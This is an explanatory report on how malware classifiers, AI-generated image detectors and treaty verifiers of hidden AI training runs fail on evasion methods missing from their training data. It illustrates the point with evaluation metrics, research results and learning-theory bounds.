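# How detectors fail on new evasion methods: unseen malware, unseen image generators and concealment from inspectors

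## What a trained detector does and how it is tested on new attacks

A detector is any procedure that labels a file, an image or a sensor record as suspicious or not. Examples include antivirus programs, the tools newsrooms use to spot synthetic photographs, and the instruments arms inspectors carry into a factory. People build detectors from known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones, so a detector's record on past attacks is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one. Security researchers know this problem mostly from malware (malicious software), and researchers who work on synthetic images face it whenever a company releases a new generator (a model that produces images, video or audio).

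The gap is hardest to handle when the defender cannot update the detector. Suppose a group of states agrees to limit the training of large AI models. At signing, the party checking compliance (the verifier) and the parties running the data centres (the operators) agree which sensors the verifier may install and which software will read them. Two years later, one operator hides a training run using a method that none of the negotiators had thought of. Will the verifier's detector still raise an alarm, and how could the verifier have estimated the odds before signing?

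An antivirus company can respond to new malware by getting a sample and shipping an update, but an inspectorate may never get a sample of a new concealment method and may have no right to change its instruments. The nuclear test-ban treaty, as published by the organisation set up to run its verification (CTBTO, 2023), names four monitoring technologies: seismic, hydroacoustic (sound under water), infrasound (sound too low to hear) and radionuclide (radioactive particles and gases). The parties can change the number of stations by a fairly simple procedure. They have also committed to examine further technologies, such as satellite monitoring, but adding one takes a treaty amendment, which a single negative vote at the amendment conference can block.

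Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar constraint. Their organisation, the OPCW, adopted a list of permitted equipment in May 1997 and changed only single items on it until the *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010). The inspected state may refuse any device that does not match its description on the list.

Those trying to evade detection can also spend a great deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, assumes opponents who might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. A government may be willing to pay for a disguise that wastes too much computing time for any company to bother with.

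### Signatures and classifiers

The oldest kind of detector looks for a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies one known attack, such as a particular run of bytes in a file. Signature matching is fast and rarely flags an innocent file, but an attacker can evade it by changing the pattern. A classifier is a detector that a computer has learned from examples labelled as innocent or not. According to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), signatures match known threats, while learned models and hand-written rules of thumb are meant to catch emerging malware and malware that has changed enough to escape the signatures.

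*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how commercial products usually check a file in stages. They first compare it with lists of known bad files and signatures, then apply a classifier that examines the file without running it, and then one that watches what the program does as it runs. Each stage passes on only the files it could not settle. The files that reach the last classifier therefore tend to be harder than average, and a test on average files will overstate how well it performs.

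### One file, from features to verdict

Suppose a Windows program arrives as an e-mail attachment and matches no known malware signature. Before a classifier can judge the file, software reduces it to features, which are measured properties of the input. The feature set that Joyce and colleagues use includes the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains any of 76 text patterns (such as web addresses), the sizes and positions of its internal sections, details of its digital signature, and any warnings another program gives when parsing it. For a Windows program, the full set is a list of 2,568 numbers. A classifier that monitors running programs instead starts from a trace, the sequence of actions a program takes, such as opening files or starting other programs.

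The classifier then turns the numbers into one score. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) uses Drebin, an Android malware detector whose method is about as simple as possible. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds weights that give known malware higher scores than innocent programs.

Using invented weights, suppose the attachment's sum starts at −2.0. Random-looking bytes, common in encrypted or compressed content, add 1.5. A certificate that the program's own author issued adds 1.2, and a few parsing warnings add 0.6, for a total of 1.3. Many detectors then convert the total s to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which here gives 0.79. The detector compares that score with a threshold, so it flags the attachment if the threshold is 0.5 and lets it through if the threshold is 0.9.

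This calculation does not check whether the file resembles anything in the training data, so a file unlike every training example still gets a score, and that score can indicate high confidence.

### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate (true-positive rate, or recall) is the share of real attacks it flags. The false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of innocent cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

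Researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Google's course page *Classification* more usefully describes the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every innocent case.

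The table below uses invented scores for ten innocent files, five attacks of a kind the detector trained on, and five attacks of a new kind.

| Files | Scores | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.15 | AUC against the innocent files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.62 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Known attacks | 0.48, 0.77, 0.86, 0.93, 0.98 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.98 |
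| New attacks | 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.33, 0.41 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.88 |

Pairing each new attack with each innocent file gives 50 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 44 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. The new attacks score higher than most innocent files, but they all score below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector catches none of them. Anyone who saw only the AUC would miss this failure. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-made images, warns that a detector can likewise rank images well and still catch few fakes if it scores nearly all images, real and generated, below its threshold.

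Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, work out the mathematics for synthetic images. Before squeezing, a well-trained detector's score for an image x estimates

log [P(x | fake) / P(x | real)] + log [P(fake) / P(real)],

with every probability taken from the training data. Now a new generator appears. If real photographs stay the same and fakes stay equally common, the correct score becomes the old one plus log [P_new(x | fake) / P_old(x | fake)]. That extra term is large for images that the old generators would hardly ever have produced, so the old score is too low for them. Yang and colleagues assume that the term is roughly constant across the new generator's images. In that case a single shift of the threshold corrects the error for all of them.

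In the invented table, moving the threshold to 0.15 catches the new material without adding false alarms, but choosing 0.15 requires a sample of that material. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list setting thresholds on the test data as a common error, because that data isn't available when someone chooses the threshold for a deployed system. The verifier who fixed everything at signing can't move the threshold, so the results in the 0.5 column apply.

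When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can also raise as many false alarms as correct ones. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, facing one attack for every hundred innocent cases. Among 100 attacks and 10,000 innocent cases, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is just under one half. Errors at this rate would annoy an antivirus company's customers, but an inspectorate would be wrong in about half of its accusations against governments, which would probably be enough to make the treaty collapse.

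Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when attacks are rare. If 1% of cases are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Some researchers therefore plot precision against detection rate and report the area under that curve, the PR-AUC. It depends on how common attacks are in the test set, so figures from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable.

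### What counts as new

"Zero-day" means different things when applied to vulnerabilities and to malware. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. The entry *zero-day vulnerability* in the dictionary of SNIA, a data storage trade association, adds that malware may or may not have exploited the flaw. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, reserves that term for attacks that do exploit an unknown flaw. Zero-day malware is malware that no deployed detector has trained on or has a signature for. A newly written program that tricks people into typing in their passwords is therefore zero-day malware even if it exploits no unknown flaw. An attacker can also use a zero-day vulnerability to deliver an old, well-catalogued program, which is not zero-day malware.

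Attacks can be new to a detector in different ways, which affect how much of its training still applies. The mildest case is a changed version of a known attack. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code or origin, and malware authors keep revising them to escape detection. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, use the term covariate drift for cases where the family stays the same but its measured features change. A revised release of a known image generator is a similar case, and so is an operator's change to the timing of a disguise that the verifier has already catalogued.

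A wholly new family or generator is harder to detect, because the detector has no earlier version to go by. The treaty example is a case of this kind. Guldemir and colleagues call the arrival of new malware families label drift. The boundary between a new version and a wholly new family or generator is not sharp, because malware authors borrow code from one another, and two generators with different names may share most of their design.

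Sometimes a known attack appears in new surroundings. Kaya and colleagues study this with malware that researchers have run in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer. The same program may behave differently on a customer's machine, and some malware hides its malicious behavior when it detects a sandbox. A classifier trained on sandbox traces can then miss a program even if its training data included a trace of that program. The image equivalent is a known generator's picture after a social network has compressed it. For the verifier, it would be a known disguise running on a chip model that nobody has measured. New surroundings also change how innocent cases look, so false alarms can rise while detections fall.

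All of these are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. When the difference builds up over time, researchers call it concept drift.

### Three ways to divide the data

Researchers test a detector by splitting labelled examples into a training set and a test set, then scoring the detector only on the test set. How they split the examples determines which kinds of novelty the test contains.

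The simplest choice is a random split. In its most common form, ten-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the examples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and score the tenth, then repeat until every part has been scored. Kan and colleagues object that shuffling will probably put at least one member of every malware family into training, so the detector only has to recognise malware related to examples it has seen. Shuffling also lets a detector train on later files and be tested on earlier ones. A good score on a random split therefore shows almost nothing about how well a detector handles new attacks, but the test can still show whether the features separate attacks from innocent cases at all, and a detector that fails it is not worth testing further.

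A split by date requires every training example to be older than every test example, which is how Joyce and colleagues divide their malware collection. Kan and colleagues add two conditions. The benign and malicious files must come from the same periods, or the classifier may learn to tell old software from recent software and still score well. The share of malware in the test set should also match the share in the real world. A test that meets all these conditions estimates how the detector would have performed if deployed on the cut-off date, and scoring it month by month shows how quickly its performance declines. But the result combines every kind of novelty that appeared in the period. If attackers spent those months making small revisions, the detector will look robust, but the test won't have measured how well it detects something wholly new.

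A held-out-method test measures how well a detector catches an attack method that was missing from its training data. Researchers train the detector on every attack method except one, then score it on the one they left out. They repeat this for each method in turn. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use this design to test detection of disguised AI training in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

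A test on held-out methods is easy to spoil. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that holding out a single generator gives misleading results if a closely related one stays in training, because the detector can learn the features they share. The whole family has to be held out. Information about the held-out method can also leak into the detector if researchers choose thresholds or features after looking at all the methods. Even when researchers avoid these errors, they usually report an average over methods, which describes how the detector does on a typical new method. A state that has studied the detector will look for a method that evades it, so the worst result among the held-out methods is probably closer to what the verifier needs to know.

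A treaty verifier can hardly split its data by date, because that requires a dated archive of real violations and a new agreement has none. It has to test the detector on evasion methods that its own staff invented and held out from training. How much this test proves depends on how much those methods differ from one another, and on whether a well-funded operator would think of one that differs even more.

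## Why a detector misses attacks unlike its training data

Detectors often miss a new attack even when they already measure something that would expose it. The cause is mostly the way training works. Training software starts with labelled examples and a family of possible detectors, such as every possible choice of weights for the features. For each candidate it computes a penalty (the loss) on every example, small when the score fits the label and large when it doesn't, and then takes the average:

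average error = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n).

Training software adjusts a detector's weights to minimise its average error on the training examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. An attack method missing from those examples does not affect this average, so nothing in the procedure favours a detector that would catch it.

### A toy detector with two features

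Suppose a detector can measure two features of each case. Feature A is a trace attackers' current tools happen to leave. Feature B is an effect the attack needs in order to work. The percentages below are invented.

| | Known attacks | Innocent cases | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with feature A | 98% | 1% | 5% |
| Share with feature B | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The training set contains 1,000 known attacks and 1,000 innocent cases. If the two features occur independently within each group, the simple rules perform as follows.

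| Rule | Known attacks missed | False alarms | Total mistakes in training | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5% |
| Flag if B | 200 | 50 | 250 | 80% |
| Flag if A or B | 4 | about 60 | about 64 | 81% |
| Flag if A and B | 216 | about 1 | about 217 | 4% |

Using A alone gives the fewest mistakes on the 2,000 training examples, so training produces that rule even when it is done correctly. The rule detects 98% of known attacks but only 5% of new ones.

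A classifier that adds up weighted features has the same problem. With enough data, A adds about 4.6 to the sum when present and subtracts 3.9 when absent, while B adds 2.8 when present and subtracts 1.6 when absent. A case with B but not A totals −1.1, which converts to a score of 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict therefore depends on A alone, although B still affects the score. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch 81% of the new attacks but raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%, and a defender has no reason to accept that increase until A has stopped working.

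If even 5% of the training attacks were of the new kind, cases with B alone would be more common among attacks than among innocent files, and the best rule would then flag them.

### Superficial features in malware detectors

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, looked for this pattern in Android malware. They call a feature discriminative if the shares of malicious and benign apps that have it differ by at least a set margin, and stable if the share of apps that have it stays within a set distance of its level in the training data. In the toy case, both features are discriminative in training, with differences of 97 and 75 percentage points, but only B stays discriminative when the new attacks arrive.

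They trained a neural network on apps from 2014 and tested it on 30 later periods up to 2021, using 110,723 benign and 20,790 malicious apps in total. The ten features that best separated the two groups in the training data stayed stable throughout, but the network's performance still declined because it relied heavily on other features whose usefulness varied over time. This is somewhat worse than the toy case, where A was at least the best single feature available. A network that combines thousands of features can apparently fit its training data using many that are only temporarily useful, while underusing better ones.

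After Android 8.0 restricted background activity, the developers of Airpush, a family of advertising malware, changed how it keeps running. The old and new versions both fetch advertisements from a web address and push them at the user through a background service, so this behavior is a more durable feature for a detector to use.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the training procedure by dividing the 2014 apps by date and adding a penalty that discourages the network from using features in ways that suit one period but not another. On apps from 2015, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.859 to 0.928. So the 2014 data contained information useful for detecting later malware that ordinary training had not extracted.

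New malware also brings features that did not exist when the detector was built, such as calls to new software libraries, but lacking these features did little harm in *Is It Overkill?*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues of Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Over that period, the number of distinct features in their data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. They retrained one detector every month on a list of 20,000 features fixed in early 2015, and another on a list that they kept refreshing. The two did about equally well for seven years, even though only about 2,100 of the fixed features still appeared in any app by the end. A third detector, which they never retrained, got steadily worse, mainly because its weighting of the old features had gone out of date.

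If the same holds for arms control, which is very uncertain, a treaty that freezes the verifier's sensors but lets it retrain the software would weaken detection much less than a treaty that freezes both. But Chen and colleagues retrained with plenty of correctly labelled new malware, whereas an inspectorate would rarely have labelled examples of new violations.

### "Real" as the default class

Image detectors can miss most fakes from unfamiliar generators while still recognizing real photographs. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a detector that earlier researchers had trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns by competing against a built-in detector. The trained detector caught about 60% of the fakes from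 two other GANs. It caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes from DALL-E and two diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, but correctly classified over 99% of the accompanying real photographs.

The detector called nearly every image real, so its accuracy works out to 51% to 52% on equal numbers of real and fake images. Random guessing would give about the same accuracy, but it would also label about half of the real photographs fake.

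To find out why, Ojha and colleagues mapped the numbers that the network computes just before it classifies an image. They compared ProGAN fakes, the photographs from the detector's training, diffusion fakes, and the photographs used to train the diffusion model. The ProGAN fakes formed a tight cluster, and the other three groups were mixed together in a second, looser one. The network had learned to recognise ProGAN's output but had not learned to recognise photographs. Ojha and colleagues call the "real" category a sink class, because anything that isn't a familiar fake ends up in it.

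Their explanation, offered as a hypothesis, closely matches the toy case. GAN images tend to contain a faint repeating pattern, visible in a plot of how much detail they have at each spatial frequency. Detecting that pattern is enough to make the training error small, and learning what real photographs have in common would barely reduce it further. Diffusion images lack the pattern, so the detector classifies them as real.

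A sink class should worry a verifier more than random failure would. If a new disguise made a detector behave erratically, staff might notice the strange results. A detector with a sink class raises no alarm, as it would if the operator were complying.

*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) shows that detectors sometimes learn features of real images as well as features of fakes. Some of the detectors' training photographs came from a WEBP-compressed collection, while the training fakes had no WEBP traces. The detectors therefore treated those traces as evidence that an image was real, and compressing a fake with WEBP moved their verdict towards "real". Rajan and Lee separated the two kinds of evidence using the network's final layer, where features with negative weights push the verdict towards "real" and those with positive weights push it towards "fake". They passed 3,000 photographs through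 the image-coding parts of two related generators, an older one that the detector had trained on and the newer FLUX. The FLUX versions triggered fewer of the "fake" features and often more of the "real" ones, probably because FLUX reproduces fine detail that the older generator blurs.

Rajan and Lee's remedy is to retrain the final layer with no negative weights allowed, so that only signs of fakery count. This improved detection of newer generators from the same family. It also deliberately makes "real" the default class. This is reasonable for checking whether an image came from a known family of generators, but it offers no protection against a generator that leaves none of the known traces.

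Ojha and colleagues instead used features from CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP wasn't trained to separate real images from fake ones, so its features weren't tied to one generator's traces. This helped a good deal, but a detector built on CLIP can still rely on superficial features. CLIP mostly encodes what an image shows, and Shuai, Fan and colleagues argue in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) that such a detector relies on this content when the traces of forgery are weak. They measured how much more alike the detector's features are for two images of the same person than for images of different people. In the network's last layer, further training on fakes reduced this gap slightly on a familiar set of faces (from 0.333 to 0.317) but increased it on two unfamiliar sets (from 0.385 to 0.398, and from 0.392 to 0.413). These changes are small,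 but there is better evidence. Detection failures were more common among images whose features CLIP's content information dominated, and suppressing this information improved results on unfamiliar data.

The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that standard classifiers in effect memorise the fingerprints of the generators they have seen. Retraining them on more modern fakes, made by diffusion models, does not restore detection of images from GANs or even from other diffusion models, according to the survey. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) reports the same over-reliance on particular generators' patterns in classifiers that use CLIP.

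### A ceiling on the error, and its limits

How much worse can a detector get when conditions change? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. In slightly simplified notation, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

Here h is the detector, S (source) stands for the training conditions, and T (target) for the conditions of use. The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of the detector's verdicts that are wrong in the conditions of use, and ε_S(h) is the same share in the training conditions.

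D measures how much the two sets of conditions differ in ways that this family of detectors can pick up. Any two detectors in the family disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new ones. D is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. Estimating it requires samples of both kinds of case, but no labels.

The square-root term allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. It shrinks as m, the number of cases drawn from each set of conditions, increases, and it grows with d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of detectors is. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single detector in the family achieves. If λ is large, no detector in the family has low error under both sets of conditions.

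The toy case shows how loose the limit can be. Suppose the family contains only two rules, "flag if A" and "flag if B", samples are unlimited, and half of the new cases are innocent and half are new attacks. Rule A has an old error of 1.5%. The two rules disagree on 13.6% of old cases and 41.5% of new ones, so ½D is the difference, 27.9 percentage points. Rule B has the lowest combined error, with 12.5% on both old and new cases, so λ is 25 points. These add up to a limit of 54.4% on rule A's new error, which is higher than the 50% error from tossing a coin. Rule A's actual new error is 48%, so the theorem holds.

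The upper limit on B's error is 65.4%, while its actual error is 12.5%. D and λ are the same for every detector in the family, so ranking detectors by this limit is the same as ranking them by their old error, which puts the wrong detector first in this example.

Under the theorem, low training error carries over to new cases if this family of detectors cannot easily tell them from the training cases (a small D) and if some single detector in the family handles both kinds well (a small λ). A high upper bound on error does not mean the detector will fail. Estimating D requires a sample of the new cases, and estimating λ requires labels for them, so a verifier cannot estimate either one at signing. The theorem also covers only overall error, which can be low even when the detector misses every attack, if attacks are rare.

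A better training method can't remove the need for both a small D and a small λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that neither is enough by itself to guarantee success for any algorithm without labelled examples from the new conditions. This holds even if the algorithm gets unlabelled new cases and the correct label for any given input never changes.

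One of their examples puts the training cases at the odd-numbered points on a line, all innocent, and the new cases at the even-numbered points, all attacks. Each detector in the family can only separate cases by a cut-off point on the line. With many closely spaced points, any stretch of the line holds nearly equal shares of the training and new cases, so D is tiny. But a detector trained on the odd points is trained only on innocent cases, so it will miss practically all the attacks. λ is close to 1, which would reveal the problem, but nobody can compute it without labels for the even points.

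### What Cohen's theorem rules out

An older result, that no procedure can identify all viruses without error, seems to limit detection even more. Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, defined a virus in *Computer Viruses* (1987) as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. A short proof of the result already appears in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

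Suppose a procedure could examine any program and always correctly report whether it is a virus. An attacker could write a program that runs this procedure on itself, then infects other programs if the procedure reports no virus and infects nothing if it reports one. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not avoid this problem, because whether a program infects anything may depend on its inputs, which the detector would then have to judge.

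Cohen's theorem rules out a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program, whatever programs people write. Cohen pointed out that no virus escapes every detection scheme, even though any particular scheme can be evaded. The theorem sets no minimum error rate on the programs that people meet in practice. A procedure that flags every program catches every virus, and a company that lets its computers run only approved software comes close to this. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, avoid the theorem by asking a narrower question about the risk of security hazards, which a procedure can always answer for a large class of program behaviours.

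A verifier also has a narrower task. It only needs to know whether certain machines are training a large model, and it may tolerate some false alarms. Cohen's proof relies on a program that can run the detector and then do the opposite of what it reports, and it gives no reason to think that a sensor on a power cable must fail.

### When a detector can learn to flag the unfamiliar

A verifier might train a detector only on recordings of permitted work, without examples of known attacks, and have it flag anything else. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when this kind of training can succeed. They call the task learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its family of detectors, for every kind of unfamiliar data the analysis covers.

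With no restriction on the unfamiliar data, the task is not learnable for any family of detectors worth considering, because unfamiliar data can overlap with familiar data. Suppose some concealed training runs produce exactly the same readings as permitted work. The verifier should let those readings pass if concealed runs are rare and flag them if they are common. Recordings of permitted work don't show which is the case, however many the verifier collects.

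Fang and colleagues prove that the task can remain unlearnable even without overlap. This happens when the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and includes detectors that accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar, even though limited flexibility normally makes learning possible. For standard fully connected neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

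Any digital sensor meets that condition, since it can record only finitely many values. But this helps very little in practice, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. Even if each of the 2,568 numbers in the Windows feature set had only two possible values, there would be about 10^773 combinations, too many for any training set to cover.

Fang and colleagues give another, more informative condition for cases with finitely many possible kinds of familiar data. The task is then learnable if and only if the family contains a detector that does about as well as possible on the familiar data and, at the same time, on every kind of unfamiliar data that might come with it. They call this compatibility. It holds if every available disguise leaves readings outside the range of permitted work and some detector in the family can tell those readings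 from permitted ones. It can fail if an operator can make concealed training look just like permitted work. Collecting more recordings can't settle which of these is true, because the answer depends on the hardware and on what disguises cost, so the verifier needs engineers to work on the problem.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm for flagging unfamiliar inputs to work everywhere. Their theory does support flagging images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

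### Drift that happens and drift that an opponent chooses

Much of the malware evidence mixes changes intended to lower a detector's accuracy with changes made for other reasons. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) uses an older classification that separates them. Malware changes because its developers fix bugs and add functions, because compilers and software libraries change, and because developers want to evade detectors.

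In the toy case, ordinary drift might reduce feature A from 98% of attacks to 90% over a year, as some attackers switch tools. A defender who checks the detection rate every month would see it fall. But an opponent who learns that the detector depends on A has a strong reason to remove A at once, and the more weight the detector gives to a feature, the more the opponent gains by removing it. Past values of D don't protect the defender, because the opponent chooses the new conditions after studying the detector. Cohen observed in 1984 that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can similarly keep a virus's activity below it.

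This limits how much the search for stable features can help a verifier. Zheng and colleagues study only malware authors who don't know how the detector works, and leave deliberate evasion for later research. Under those conditions, a feature can look stable for ten years because nobody had a reason to change it. A feature is invariant in a stronger sense if the attacker can't remove it without giving up the purpose of the attack, and a record of past attacks can't establish that by itself.

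In practice, whether an operator suppresses a feature usually depends on how much it would cost, and a government may be willing to pay more than a company would. A verifier choosing which features to rely on therefore needs to estimate the cost of suppressing each one and how much the operator would be willing to spend.

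## New malware families and files that no antivirus product caught

Researchers have often reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for malware detectors. Kan and colleagues argue in TESSERACT (2018, with a longer version in 2024) that such scores owe a lot to how researchers divide their data.

### Testing detectors in date order

Besides a split by date, their rules require malicious and innocent files from the same periods and a realistic share of malware in the test. Breaking the rule about the share of malware can change a result a great deal. Suppose a detector catches half of all malware and flags 2% of innocent apps. If 100 apps out of 1,000 are malicious, it raises 50 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for a precision of 74% and an F1 of 0.60. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, it raises 450 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and F1 rises to 0.67 although the detector is the same. Kan and colleagues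 put the real share of malware among Android apps at about 10%. When they trained the Drebin detector on a set that was 90% malware, it scored 0.80 on later apps with the same share of malware and 0.39 on a realistic mix.

To summarise performance over time, they score the detector separately for each month and compute the area under the resulting curve, which they call area under time (AUT):

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2.

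N is the number of months and P(k) is the score in month k, usually F1. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 has midpoints of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so its AUT is 0.75. A detector that scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.45 also has an AUT of 0.75, but it performs much worse by the end. For anyone who can't replace a detector, the scores in the last months matter as well as the AUT.

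Kan and colleagues applied this to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, had 0.84. When both were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next 48 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin had 0.49. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in each of the last two. DeepDrebin did slightly better than Drebin in the second year and slightly worse in the other three, so the more flexible model was no better overall on later apps.

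For the first two years, precision held steady while the detection rate fell, so a security team that watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

A defender can catch some of the missed malware by accepting more false alarms. Over the 48 months, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 innocent ones. Kan and colleagues also trained it on the 2014 data after removing innocent apps until 95% of the training set was malware. That version missed only 5,878 malicious apps but wrongly flagged 48,891 innocent ones. This is about six extra false alarms for each extra catch, a rate that an inspectorate could hardly accept.

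### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

A test can follow all of these rules and still give misleading results. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five Android malware detectors on two published datasets that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent, which both cover 2014 to 2018. (Transcendent has exactly as many apps as the dataset of Kan and colleagues, so it is probably the same collection.) Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year, tested it on the next, and averaged the AUT over the four pairs of years. They also built a dataset of apps from 2021 to 2023, and the last column gives the average AUT on it.

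| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent | New dataset, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Every detector scored 0.16 to 0.20 worse on Transcendent than on APIGraph. Drebin, DeepDrebin and HCC scored within 0.03 of each other on both datasets, so the dataset mattered far more than which of those three detectors was used.

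Chow and colleagues looked for the cause in decisions that the older rules leave open, such as where the apps come from. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps were on Google Play, while 82% of its malware was in VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector can do well on such data by recognising an app's origin. To test this, they trained Drebin on new samples with benign apps from one source and malware from another. Drebin's F1 was 0.90 on test apps chosen the same way, and 0.08 when they swapped the sources.

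A detector's measured performance also depends on how researchers define malware. They usually label files with VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus products. APIGraph counts an app as malicious if at least 15 products flag it, and Transcendent requires only 4. A high threshold tends to select malware that is easy to recognise. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of 4, the AUT of HCC, the strongest detector on that dataset, hardly changed, but with a threshold of 2 it fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

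The dates in both datasets are not fully reliable, because they record when an app was built or first submitted to VirusTotal, which can be well before its release on a market. Chow and colleagues re-sorted the apps in Transcendent by the date an archive collected them, usually within days of publication. The performance of all five detectors then declined more during 2017 and early 2018. With the original dates, it had looked stable in that period.

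A detector's score also depends partly on luck in the choice of test year. On Transcendent, Drebin had an AUT of 0.63 for 2017 and 0.80 for 2018.

The new dataset contains only Google Play apps, dated by upload, and counts an app as malicious if two antivirus products flagged it. No detector averaged more than 0.46 on it. Both the newer malware and the labels, which let in more borderline cases, could have lowered the scores, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Chow and colleagues also reviewed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of the five recommendations the researchers had made, so most published detection figures for Android are probably too optimistic.

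### Families that appear only after training

All of these tests mix new families with new versions of old ones. Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 partly to separate the two. They collected files first uploaded to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They took the same number each week and discarded near-duplicates within the week. The dataset has about 3.2 million files in six formats, mostly Windows programs, with some Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The first 52 weeks (2,626,000 files) are for training and the last 12 weeks (606,000 files) are for testing. Half of the files in each part are malicious.

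The classifier consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about a file's features. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary change in malware over the 12 test weeks only slightly reduced the classifier's performance. It caught 94.5% of malware in that period at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its PR-AUC was 0.997.

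That figure is almost no guide to how well the classifier detects new families. Seventy-five families have at least ten files each in the test weeks and none in training. Together they contribute 2,709 files, less than 1% of the malware in the test, so missing all of them would lower the overall detection rate by less than a percentage point.

Joyce and colleagues therefore evaluated the classifier separately on the 2,709 files, against all 303,000 benign files from the test weeks. The PR-AUC was 0.899. They conclude that the classifier detects new versions of known families well but does clearly worse on new families.

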